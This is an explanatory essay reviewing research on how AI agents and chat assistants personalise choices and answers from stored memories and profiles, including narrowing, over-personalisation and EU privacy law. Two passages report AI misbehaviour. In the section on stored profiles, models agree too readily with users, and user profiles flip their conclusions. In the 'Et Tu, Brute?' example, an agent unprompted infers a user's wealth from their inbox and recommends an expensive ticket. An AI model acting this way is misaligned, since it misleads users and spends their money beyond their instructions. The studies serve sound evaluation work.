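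### Choosing between pages people already followed

The first study used Facebook data from 2007 to 2012 that users had shared with researchers through the myPersonality app. Matz and colleagues took 110 pages followed by each of 1,000 Americans, or 110,000 choices in all. The pages represented singers, newspapers, brands and pastimes such as "Grilling Out". The researchers set aside ten of each person's pages and paired the other 100 at random. GPT-4o chose one page from each pair, both as a generic agent with no information about the user and as a personalised agent. The personalised agent was given the ten pages, the user's age and gender, and a summary of up to 20 lines that GPT-4o had written from the user's status updates.

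The user already followed both pages in every pair, so neither choice could be one the user disliked. Matz and colleagues compared the agents with a baseline that picked one page from each pair at random. If an agent's 50 picks were consistently more popular or more alike than the random ones, the agent's own leanings were responsible. This design can't measure accuracy, because no pair has a right answer and a random pick doesn't show which page the user would have chosen.

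The next table gives the differences from the baseline in standard deviations (Cohen's *d*). For the last column, the researchers averaged the personality scores of each page's followers and measured how much these averages varied across the pages chosen for one person.

| | Distinctiveness | Spread across topics | Variety in followers' personalities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic agent | −0.21 | −0.21 | +0.12 |
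| Personalised agent | −0.08 | −0.31 | −0.09 |

Both agents favoured popular pages, but the generic agent's preference was more than two and a half times as strong. The personalised agent narrowed the range of topics more. All of these effects are small, perhaps because the agents could choose only between two pages the person already liked, which left little room for error. The researchers had to drop about 8,000 of the 50,000 pairs because an agent, usually the generic one, failed to name one of the two pages.

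### Choosing films, books and podcasts

The second study gave the agents more freedom. Its 348 participants browsed catalogues of 150 films, 150 books and 150 podcasts, and picked 10 to 15 items from each. GPT-5-mini then picked the same number for each person. The main personalised agent used a summary of up to 20 lines that GPT-5.2 wrote from the person's messages to ChatGPT. Other versions received the person's own picks from the same catalogue, with or without the summary, and had to choose different items.

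The table shows how far each agent's picks were from the participants' own, in standard deviations. "Variety of content" is how much the items' descriptions differed in meaning. Matz and colleagues call this "psychological diversity", although it compares texts such as plot summaries.

| What the agent knew | How it chose | Distinctiveness | Spread across genres | Variety of content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
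| Nothing | All at once | −1.42 | +0.25 | +0.26 |
| Summary | All at once | +0.48 | −0.02 | −0.17 |
| Past choices | All at once | −0.13 | −0.04 | −0.27 |
| Summary and past choices | All at once | +0.45 | −0.02 | +0.02 |
| Nothing | One at a time | −1.57 | −0.69 | −0.13 |
| Summary | One at a time | +0.37 | −0.14 | −0.38 |
| Past choices | One at a time | +0.32 | −1.36 | −0.94 |
| Summary and past choices | One at a time | +0.46 | −0.72 | −0.58 |
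| Random selection | | +0.63 | +0.36 | +0.46 |

The first two rows show the trade-off that Matz and colleagues emphasise. The generic agent chose items that were far more popular than those people chose, but also more varied, perhaps because every genre has hits. The agent with a summary did not favour hits in this way, but its choices were more alike in content.

The trade-off can be avoided. An agent that had both the summary and the past choices, and picked everything at once, made choices as diverse as the participants' own. But when the agents picked one item at a time, all of them narrowed the range, including the generic one. The narrowing was worst for the agent that relied on past choices, because each new pick was added to the record that guided the next. For example, picking a drama about monks made it more likely to pick another. This matters because people who delegate such decisions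 will often want one film for tonight rather than twelve at once.

Matz and colleagues conclude that choosing one item at a time worsens the loss of both diversity and distinctiveness. Their figures support this for diversity but not consistently for distinctiveness, since the agent given past choices picked *less* popular items when it chose them one at a time.

### More distinctive than the person

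With a summary, the agent chose less popular items than the participants had chosen for themselves. Random selection scored even higher, at +0.63, without using any information about the participants, so this result alone doesn't show that the agent had personalised well by finding tastes that people neglect when they browse. People lean towards popular items to some extent, so any method that gives popularity less weight will produce choices that look more distinctive than theirs.

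The agent's picks weren't random, though, because they were less varied in content than people's own picks, and random picks would have been more varied. One would expect less popular and more similar picks from an agent that exaggerates the tastes it has information about. Ruth's messages to ChatGPT might mention her parish and her English classes but never *Titanic*, which she has seen five times. A summary would describe a devout woman with serious interests, and an agent that matched films to this description would pick the film about the monks.

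If the extra distinctiveness reflected the person, participants with unusual tastes should have received more unusual picks than participants with ordinary tastes. With most kinds of personalisation, they generally did not. The agents given past choices did better on this test, especially when they made all their picks at once.

The popularity measure adds to the problem because it would rate an agent as highly distinctive even if the agent recommended *Into Great Silence* to all 348 people. Matz and colleagues did not ask participants to rate the agents' lists, so the evidence that the agents exaggerate is indirect.

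The person's own mix of popular and obscure items would be a better target than distinctiveness. In *Aligning Recommendations with User Popularity Preferences*, Schirmer, Martynec and colleagues (2026) compare the whole range of popularity in a user's history with the range in the recommendations. Matching an average is not enough, because four films with a popularity of 20 would match Ruth's median but include neither a hit like *Titanic* nor anything as obscure as *Of Gods and Men*. The researchers' method nudges a recommender towards hits for some users and away from them for others. It improved the match for individual users without making the recommendations less accurate, though they tested it on conventional recommender systems rather than language-model agents.

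### One known fact affects unrelated choices

Models could also exaggerate because they apply a known fact about a person too widely. In *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control*, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had models choose for simulated users who either liked or disliked risk. Changing a user's attitude to risk also changed unrelated choices, such as whether to pick a phone case in vivid tangerine or muted pewter.

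The researchers then told five open models that the user had no preference about colour, or about whatever else the unrelated choice involved. In 38% to 76% of 477 test scenarios, depending on the model, changing the first trait still moved the probability of the unrelated choice by more than 15 percentage points. When the description stated a definite preference instead, this happened in at most 3.6% of scenarios. Even when a model correctly reported that the user had no colour preference, the user's attitude to risk could still affect the choice. Ruth would therefore have to tell her agent that she is Catholic and also what she likes in each area where her religion makes no difference.

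The same mistake can cost money. In an example from *Et Tu, Brute?* (2026), a study of agents with access to private data, an agent searched a user's inbox before recommending a flight. It found three emails about finance and inferred that the user would pay more for a seat, though nobody had told it to consider the user's wealth. It then recommended a $601 business-class ticket although a $91 ticket was available.

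An agent can also be right about a person's taste and still make a bad choice. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude agents bought and sold real belongings for 69 employees after interviews of less than ten minutes. One agent bought an employee a snowboard identical to the one he already had.

### Alternatives to a single summary

A 20-line summary can blur together interests that a person keeps apart. *From Atom to Community* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead stores each interest as a separate memory linked to the behaviour behind it. Someone who mostly watches comedies but sometimes wants science fiction has two records, and the system retrieves whichever fits the items on offer. On three recommendation datasets, this produced more accurate and more diverse recommendations than earlier methods. It could help an agent consider *Paddington 2* for Ruth, and not only films about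 monks.

Research on older recommender systems also suggests that the two kinds of variety need not trade off. *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (2026) reports earlier findings that traditional algorithms made users more alike without greatly narrowing what each one consumed. Stored profiles can also narrow a chat assistant's answers, even when the user isn't asking it to choose anything.

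### Newer models

GPT-4o made the choices in the first study and is now old. The second study partly replicates the first with GPT-5-mini, which is newer but small. Both models come from OpenAI. There seems to be no published replication with the leading models of late 2026.

Jee and Shaw (2026) provide the closest check on generic choices in *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models*. They asked eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which of two films they preferred. The models chose critically acclaimed films that had not been box-office hits over hits without critical acclaim in 66% to 88% of comparisons, and the larger model in each family favoured the acclaimed films more. So a model without information about a user does not always choose what is popular, but it may still choose the same acclaimed films for everyone.

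The models' rankings depended heavily on the wording of the request. When Jee and Shaw asked four of the models what they would recommend to a general audience, the new rankings correlated at only about 0.3 with those based on preference. In their first study, Matz and colleagues asked the generic agent which page it would *recommend* and the personalised agent which page the user would *prefer*, so some of the difference between the two agents may come from this wording.

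What a shopping agent buys also depends on the model. *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (2026), a review, describes early evidence that agents concentrate demand on a few products, and that a model update can substantially change which ones. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) found that different models gave the same products very different market shares. An agent's default choice therefore may not match average human taste.

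### From tastes to convictions

Nobody in Matz and colleagues' studies delegated a religious or political decision. Their results may not apply to such decisions, because variety is more valuable in some choices than in others. Suppose Ruth, a Republican who supports refugees, asked an agent to give $50 a month to good causes. An agent that alternated between a refugee charity and a campaign to reduce admissions would make more varied donations than one that always gave to the charity, but it would represent her worse. Exaggeration, however, could do more harm here than with films. An agent that relied too heavily on her being a Republican might send all the money to the campaign.

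Many people would not let an agent make the final decision for them. *Preference Is Not Permission* (2026) cites a survey of 25,590 people in which 74% would delegate routine shopping tasks, but only about one in ten would let an agent complete a purchase on its own. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 289 American adults about 45 tasks. People were less willing to automate a task when they worried that automation would make it less fulfilling, and many wanted the agent to do much of the work while they made the final decision.

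Letting people make the final choice may protect their individual tastes fairly well. In Matz and colleagues' second study, some participants saw catalogues that ChatGPT had sorted for a general audience or for them personally, and the sorting made almost no difference to how distinctive or diverse their choices were. But asking people to approve an agent's choices offers little protection if they don't notice its mistakes. In Anthropic's experiment, a less capable model negotiated worse prices, yet participants rated its deals as just as fair as the stronger model's.

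People also differ in how much freedom they allow an agent. *Preference Is Not Permission* reports that 30 to 40 of a person's decisions about when an agent may buy something predicted their later decisions better than any general rule it tested.

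## Chat assistants that remember their users

A chat assistant with memory can learn about its users without anyone setting out to teach it. Suppose Ruth started using one in March, when she asked for a worksheet on the past tense and mentioned that most of the students in her Tuesday class had fled Sudan. In April she asked for a recipe for a lamb dish that could wait until she got home from the Easter Vigil. In June she asked for help shortening a speech to the county's Republican women. In July she pasted in a student's essay about fasting during Ramadan and asked for simple corrections.

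In September Ruth asks how to talk to her brother about refugees. To use the earlier conversations, the assistant has to extract lasting facts about her, decide which matter for this question, and use them to improve its answer. It could fail at any step. It might have wrongly recorded that she fasts during Ramadan. It might treat her taste in lamb as relevant. Or it might pick the right facts, open with "As a Catholic who teaches refugees", and then give the advice it would give anyone.

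*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, 2026) examined 2,050 ChatGPT memories from 80 users and found that the system had created 96% of them on its own. About half of the memories contained psychological insights about the user, and 84% were directly grounded in what the user had told ChatGPT.

### Testing the three steps on real conversations

Researchers usually test personalisation on synthetic users. A language model invents a person and writes that person's conversations, and often a model also grades the results. Zhang, Liu and August (2026), in *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, instead tested each step of personalisation with human judges and real conversations from WildChat, a public collection of exchanges between users and ChatGPT.

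For the first step, Llama 3.3 70B extracted attributes of 47 real users and 30 synthetic ones. Three paid annotators then compared 1,983 of these attributes with the conversations they came from. They judged an additional 22% of the attributes from real conversations to be problematic, compared with those from synthetic ones.

GPT-5.4 sorted the 1,225 attributes that annotators had doubted or rejected. In 54% of cases, the model had turned a single event into a lasting trait. For example, it inferred from one translation request that a user was learning French. In another 16%, it had mistaken the content of a task for a fact about the user, such as crediting someone with five years in marketing that came from a fictional cover letter. Ruth's supposed Ramadan fast would be an error of this kind. Synthetic conversations probably lead to fewer of these errors because their designers write them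 to reveal a user's preferences, whereas real people mostly want to get something done.

Many of these errors are easy to fix. Zhang, Liu and August trained a small model to flag unsupported attributes and sent those back for revision. In a test on 250 attributes, the share that annotators accepted rose from 58% to more than 90%. But the annotators had never met the users, so they could check only whether a conversation supported an attribute. A cautious system might therefore drop the true attribute "Ruth is Catholic" because one mention of the Easter Vigil is weak evidence.

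In the second step, the annotators and five models decided which attributes should affect the answer to a given request. They all used the same broad definition, which counted an attribute as relevant if it would change the answer in any way. Each annotator marked about 20% of the attributes as relevant, while the models marked 40% to 60%. Claude Sonnet 4.6's scores imply that, out of 100 attributes, it would select about 40, and the annotators would reject 25 of those. It would miss only about three that they considered relevant.

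The models also agreed with one another more than the annotators did. Cohen's kappa averaged 0.60 between models, 0.43 between annotators and 0.30 between a model and an annotator. A second model asked to check the first one's selection would therefore often confirm its mistakes. Searching for attributes that resemble the request did worse than asking a model to select them.

Training on the annotators' decisions helped here too. Before training, a small Qwen model marked "the user is creative" as relevant to a question about the difference between a mode and a scale in music. After training, it classed the question as factual and left the attribute out. The share of its selections that annotators agreed with rose from 27% to 61%. However, it also missed about a third of the attributes they considered relevant, up from 6%.

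In the last step, the models received only attributes that most annotators had called relevant, and wrote one answer with them and one without. Annotators rated 54.6% of the personalised answers as no better than the generic ones. Their average rating was 3.18 on a scale from 1 to 5, where 3 means no preference. Models that judged the same answers gave average ratings between 3.41 and 4.02, so a developer who relied on them would overestimate the benefit. Several of the open models gave higher ratings to answers that explicitly mentioned an attribute, but the annotators hardly cared about this.

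### When users judge their own memories

The annotators did not know the users, so they may not have noticed when an answer suited a particular user. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) avoids this problem by asking the users themselves. In that study, 87 people built memory profiles from their own ChatGPT histories and recent experiences. They then compared the answers that the same model gave to their own past questions with and without those memories.

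| Instruction to the model | Preferred the answer with memories | Preferred the answer without | About the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use memories only if they clearly improve the answer | 43.3% | 40.6% | 16.1% |
| Use them where relevant | 38.7% | 41.9% | 19.4% |
| Use them whenever possible | 34.6% | 49.3% | 16.2% |

Although the middle row shows a near tie, memory helped with some models and hurt with others. With Claude Opus 5, users preferred the answer with memories in 48.1% of cases and the one without in 36.5%. Memories gave GPT-5.2 a similar advantage. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, users preferred the answer without memories by 59.5% to 30.7%.

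The study also concentrated on cases where memory made a large difference, keeping only the 15 of each person's 100 questions where the memories had changed the answer most. In ordinary use, many answers would be nearly the same with or without memories. People weren't always sure of their own preferences either. When ten of them repeated 75 comparisons three days later, they favoured the same answer 68% of the time.

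### Preferences stated once and preferences never stated

An assistant also has to keep track of preferences over a long history. In *Towards Natural Personalization*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2026) built a test from 100 synthetic users who reveal their preferences in four ways. A user may state a preference directly, mention it in a conversation about something else, imply it through tone, or, in the hardest version, reveal it gradually over several conversations. For example, a user plans to join a gym, later admits to not sticking with it, and then says they felt great after a group dance class. The assistant must then suggest ways to stay active.

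Models did worse as the hints became subtler, as the history grew from about 2,000 to 142,000 tokens, and as more unrelated conversation separated the hints from the question. GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini declined the most, mainly because they started with higher scores. The other models seldom used a preference even when the user had stated it plainly. A reminder was often enough. For the two GPT-5 models, adding one sentence telling them to review the user's past preferences helped about as much as more elaborate methods, unless the history was too long for them.

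*LifeSim* (2026) tested models with simulated users. As the history grew, models kept satisfying explicit requests but got worse at satisfying wishes they had to infer. Having the model write and update a summary of the user's preferences was not enough to fix this.

*JARVIS-Bench* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could infer real people's lifestyle preferences from logs of their daily activities. For 28 to 44 days, 42 participants logged their meals, work, exercise, shopping and other activities. They also answered 100 multiple-choice questions about their preferences, and 54 models, including some of the leading models of late 2026, tried to predict their answers. The best score from the full log was 55.0%, compared with 25% for random guessing. A persona description and a deliberately vague summary of the survey answers raised the best score to 73.2%. An assistant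 could not normally score that high, because the summary came from the same answers the models had to predict.

Even 55.0% may be too high an estimate for real behaviour, which leaves fewer clues than these logs. About half of the logged events were synthetic, and the researchers had designed some of them to express the preferences in question.

Real histories are also uneven. *CoPersona* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a user's record may contain plenty about entertainment and almost nothing about values. It treats such a gap as missing evidence, not as a sign that the user has no values. The system fills the gap with information from users who are similar in other respects, and it outperformed earlier methods in several domains.

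For someone like Ruth, this remedy could be worse than leaving the gap. If she had never mentioned her students, the system would infer her views on refugees from those of other churchgoing Republicans who cook lamb. Such a guess may be right for most of them, but it replaces her individual residual with a group average.

Guo and colleagues' test also rewards some inferences of this kind. In one example, a user's taste for home-cooked food, hiking and cosmetics not tested on animals implies a preference for eco-friendly cleaning products. The test's rules forbid inferences based on stereotypes, but these are harder to distinguish from acceptable inferences in politics, where ChatGPT seems to have inferred a user's views on border barriers from their views on guns and abortion.

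### Using a preference where it does not belong

Suppose Ruth has told the assistant that she likes to quote scripture in her letters, then asks it to write to a student's landlord about a broken boiler. Most people would see that the preference doesn't apply here. Jang, Jun and Lee (2026), in *Over-Personalization Is a Decision Failure*, found that models often recognise an unsuitable preference when asked about it directly, yet still use it when they write the answer.

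The table shows results for one of the models, Ministral 3 14B, on the BenchPreS benchmark. GPT-5.4 scored the answers from 1 to 10.

| What the model had to do | Unsuitable preferences it correctly rejected | Use of suitable preferences (higher is better) | Use of unsuitable preferences (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only decide which preferences apply | 79% | | |
| Only answer | | 7.16 | 9.04 |
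| Decide and then answer, in one request | 66% | 8.21 | 6.87 |
| Decide in one request, answer in another | | 8.39 | 3.32 |

Jang, Jun and Lee tested whether the model lost the information about which preferences were suitable once it had to write. They trained simple classifiers on the model's internal numerical states. Even when the model was only answering, the classifiers could usually detect whether a preference applied, so the information was still there. When models had to decide and answer in one request, they mostly followed their own decisions, so wrong decisions were a larger problem than failures to follow them.

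The researchers then measured how strongly a model leaned towards using each preference:

decision score = ln(probability of "apply") − ln(probability of "suppress")

They calculated this score when the model made its decision, before it had written any answer. Telling Ministral 3 14B that it would have to write a personalised answer afterwards raised the average score by 2.44, which multiplies the odds of using a preference by about 11.5. For example, a 10% chance of quoting scripture to the landlord would become 56%. Telling it to write "Task completed." afterwards raised the score by only 0.19, so having a second task was not the cause.

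The model could still tell suitable preferences from unsuitable ones about as well as before, but its threshold for using one was lower. Subtracting the average rise from each score increased the share of unsuitable preferences the model rejected by 23 percentage points.

An assistant's developer could adopt the simpler remedy of making the decision in a separate request. It worked less well on a second benchmark, where the score for using unsuitable preferences stayed between 4.5 and 6.2 for all four models tested. Those models had between 8 and 31 billion parameters, so the bias may be smaller in the largest commercial systems. But the models in Zhang, Liu and August's study, which included GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, also selected too many attributes.

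### The costs of a stored profile

Even a suitable preference can make an answer worse. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, had 13 models answer questions with a user profile, with memories of earlier conversations, with both, or with neither. The profile covered ten attributes, such as age, job, health, emotional state and preferences. The researchers tested for three problems, each with its own set of questions:

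- bringing up personal details in answers that did not call for them
- leaving out options that would have been useful to that user
- agreeing too readily with the user, which researchers call sycophancy

This table gives the averages across the 13 models. All the scores run from 0 to 100, and higher is better.

| | No user data | Profile | Memories | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding irrelevant personal details | 100.0 | 50.9 | 95.4 | 54.0 |
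| Including useful options | 81.3 | 43.5 | 55.0 | 39.6 |
| Resisting the user's bias | 86.9 | 30.9 | 67.3 | 25.3 |

With both kinds of data, the scores fell by averages of 45.9, 41.7 and 61.7 points. The profile caused most of the drop. One likely reason is that the model always received the whole profile, whereas the software first checked whether a question called for memories. Models also differed greatly. With both kinds of data, GPT-5.4 mini scored 96.5 for avoiding irrelevant details, while Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 15.6.

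Personalised answers leave out suggestions that would be useful to the user, not just ones that don't suit them. The researchers collected all the suggestions that models had made for a question, about 20 on average, and identified which would be useful to a particular person. A personalised answer omitted more than half of the useful ones. What it omitted varied with attributes such as gender, age and physical health, often along stereotyped lines. Agents that choose for people narrow the range in a similar way, but a user who asks for advice may not realise that the assistant has already left out some options. However, longer lists score better on this measure, and someone who wants only two good ideas may not mind missing the rest.

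The evidence on agreement is stronger. When the researchers reversed the preference in a profile, for example from favouring A over B to B over A, 94.8% of the answers switched sides too, so the profile was changing the models' conclusions and not just their tone. Even without a profile, Gemini 2.5 Flash took the side of people who were clearly at fault in a personal dispute in 67.5% of cases, and it did so more often with one.

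Making Gemini 2.5 Pro first reason about whether it needed the user data fixed only part of this problem. Its score for avoiding irrelevant details rose from 21.5 to 81.0, but its score for useful options rose only from 22.1 to 36.3, and its score for resisting the user's bias from 0.4 to 21.0. This makes sense because a relevance check removes only irrelevant facts. If Ruth asks whether the country should admit more refugees, her own opinion is relevant, and the assistant may still agree with her too readily.

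The profiles did not include religion or politics, and models wrote the memories and assigned most of the scores. Human annotators agreed with the automated judgments about 84% to 90% of the time. They also found that changes that lowered a score did not always make the answer less useful. It may be appropriate for an assistant to adapt to a user's grief, though not in an answer about tax.

### Whether to adapt to a user's beliefs

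In *The benefits, risks and bounds of personalizing the alignment of large language models...* (2024), Kirk, Vidgen, Röttger and Hale argued that personalised models could give people more autonomy and serve groups that a single default represents badly. They also warned of lost privacy, over-reliance and political polarisation. They proposed that governments set outer limits, that companies add their own, and that users adapt the model as they like within both.

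Religious users have good reason to want an assistant that remembers them, since assistants rarely mention religion in everyday advice. An assistant that remembered Ruth's faith could suggest that she and her brother start from the Gospel they both grew up with, and she would not have to explain her parish each time.

Part of the case against assistants remembering users' beliefs is that they may extract the wrong belief, apply it too often or assume that a person shares all of their party's views. A perfectly accurate profile would not remove every objection, because an assistant that knew exactly what Ruth thought about refugees could still leave out every good argument on the other side.

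*PersistBench* (2026), which tests when models should disregard what they remember, includes instructions at two extremes. One set tells the model never to mention a user's beliefs from memory and to personalise only on request. The other tells it to frame answers around the user's beliefs and values, and states that "a personalized response is always better than a generic one", which the people who judged their own memories would disagree with.

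A better rule would depend on what the user is asking for. If Ruth asks for a letter to her congressman, her beliefs are the substance, and leaving them out would misrepresent her. If she asks how to approach her brother, they should influence the examples and the tone. If she asks how refugees affect local wages, they should not change the answer. The same stored fact is essential in the first case and harmful in the last, so an assistant that stores it still has to decide how to use it for each request.

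### Legal and product limits on memory

European law restricts the storage itself. Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, prohibits processing data that reveal someone's religious beliefs or political opinions unless an exception applies, such as the person's explicit consent for a specific purpose. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the article also covers data that reveal such traits indirectly. If Ruth lived in Dublin, a note that she needs recipes for after the Easter Vigil could therefore count as religious data, even without the word "Catholic".

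The European Commission proposed a reform of the EU's digital laws on 19 November 2025, according to the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*. An earlier draft would have changed how the GDPR treats sensitive data. *EDPB chair relieved changes to sensitive data scope dropped from GDPR amendments* (Newman, 2025) reports that the Commission dropped this change from the final proposal.

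The proposal does contain a narrower exception. *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus*, a slide presentation, describes it as allowing "incidental or residual" processing of sensitive data when companies develop or operate AI systems, and notes that its scope needs to be clarified. The mention of the Easter Vigil in Ruth's recipe request might well be incidental. A memory that the assistant saves so that it can use her religion later is harder to call incidental.

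The EU's institutions had not agreed on the GDPR changes by mid-2026, according to ZTFR's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* (2026). They had reached a provisional deal on a separate set of AI rules on 7 May 2026, as Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) reports.

Companies can also set their own limits. When OpenAI began testing ChatGPT's memory in February 2024, it said it was steering the system away from proactively remembering sensitive information, such as health details, unless a user asked it to. OpenAI did not mention religion or politics in that announcement.

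ChatGPT does not seem to have followed a firm rule against storing political opinions in 2025. In the experiment by Karadal and Keküllüoğlu, it saved some opinions only when told to, but it saved a preference for gun control over gun rights at the first attempt, without being told to. Either a ban on political memories or a rule against saving them unless asked would have blocked that entry.

### Beliefs a model misses and beliefs it does not keep

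If an assistant's answer to Ruth in September doesn't take her church into account, she can't tell why. The assistant may have failed to infer her religion from the Easter Vigil, it may have had the fact but treated it as irrelevant, or a rule may have stopped it from saving the fact. All three produce the same generic answer, but only the failure to infer her religion is a limit on what the model can capture.

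Ruth could find out more by mentioning her faith in the new conversation. If the answer then improves, the model was able to use the information but either didn't have it or had it and didn't use it. If it responds with clichés about Catholics, better memory would not help. If the assistant lets her see her saved memories, she could also check whether it had recorded her religion.

A user may also want an assistant to forget their beliefs. Someone who is leaving a church, or whose family shares the account, could have good reason to prefer this, and for them even an accurate record would be a failure of the product.

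The same caution limits the research. Participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* were told to leave out sensitive information. Guo and colleagues' list of 37 topics includes snacks, commuting and home decoration, but neither religion nor politics. Researchers therefore know much more about how assistants handle remembered everyday preferences, such as a dislike of the gym, than about how they handle a user's religion.
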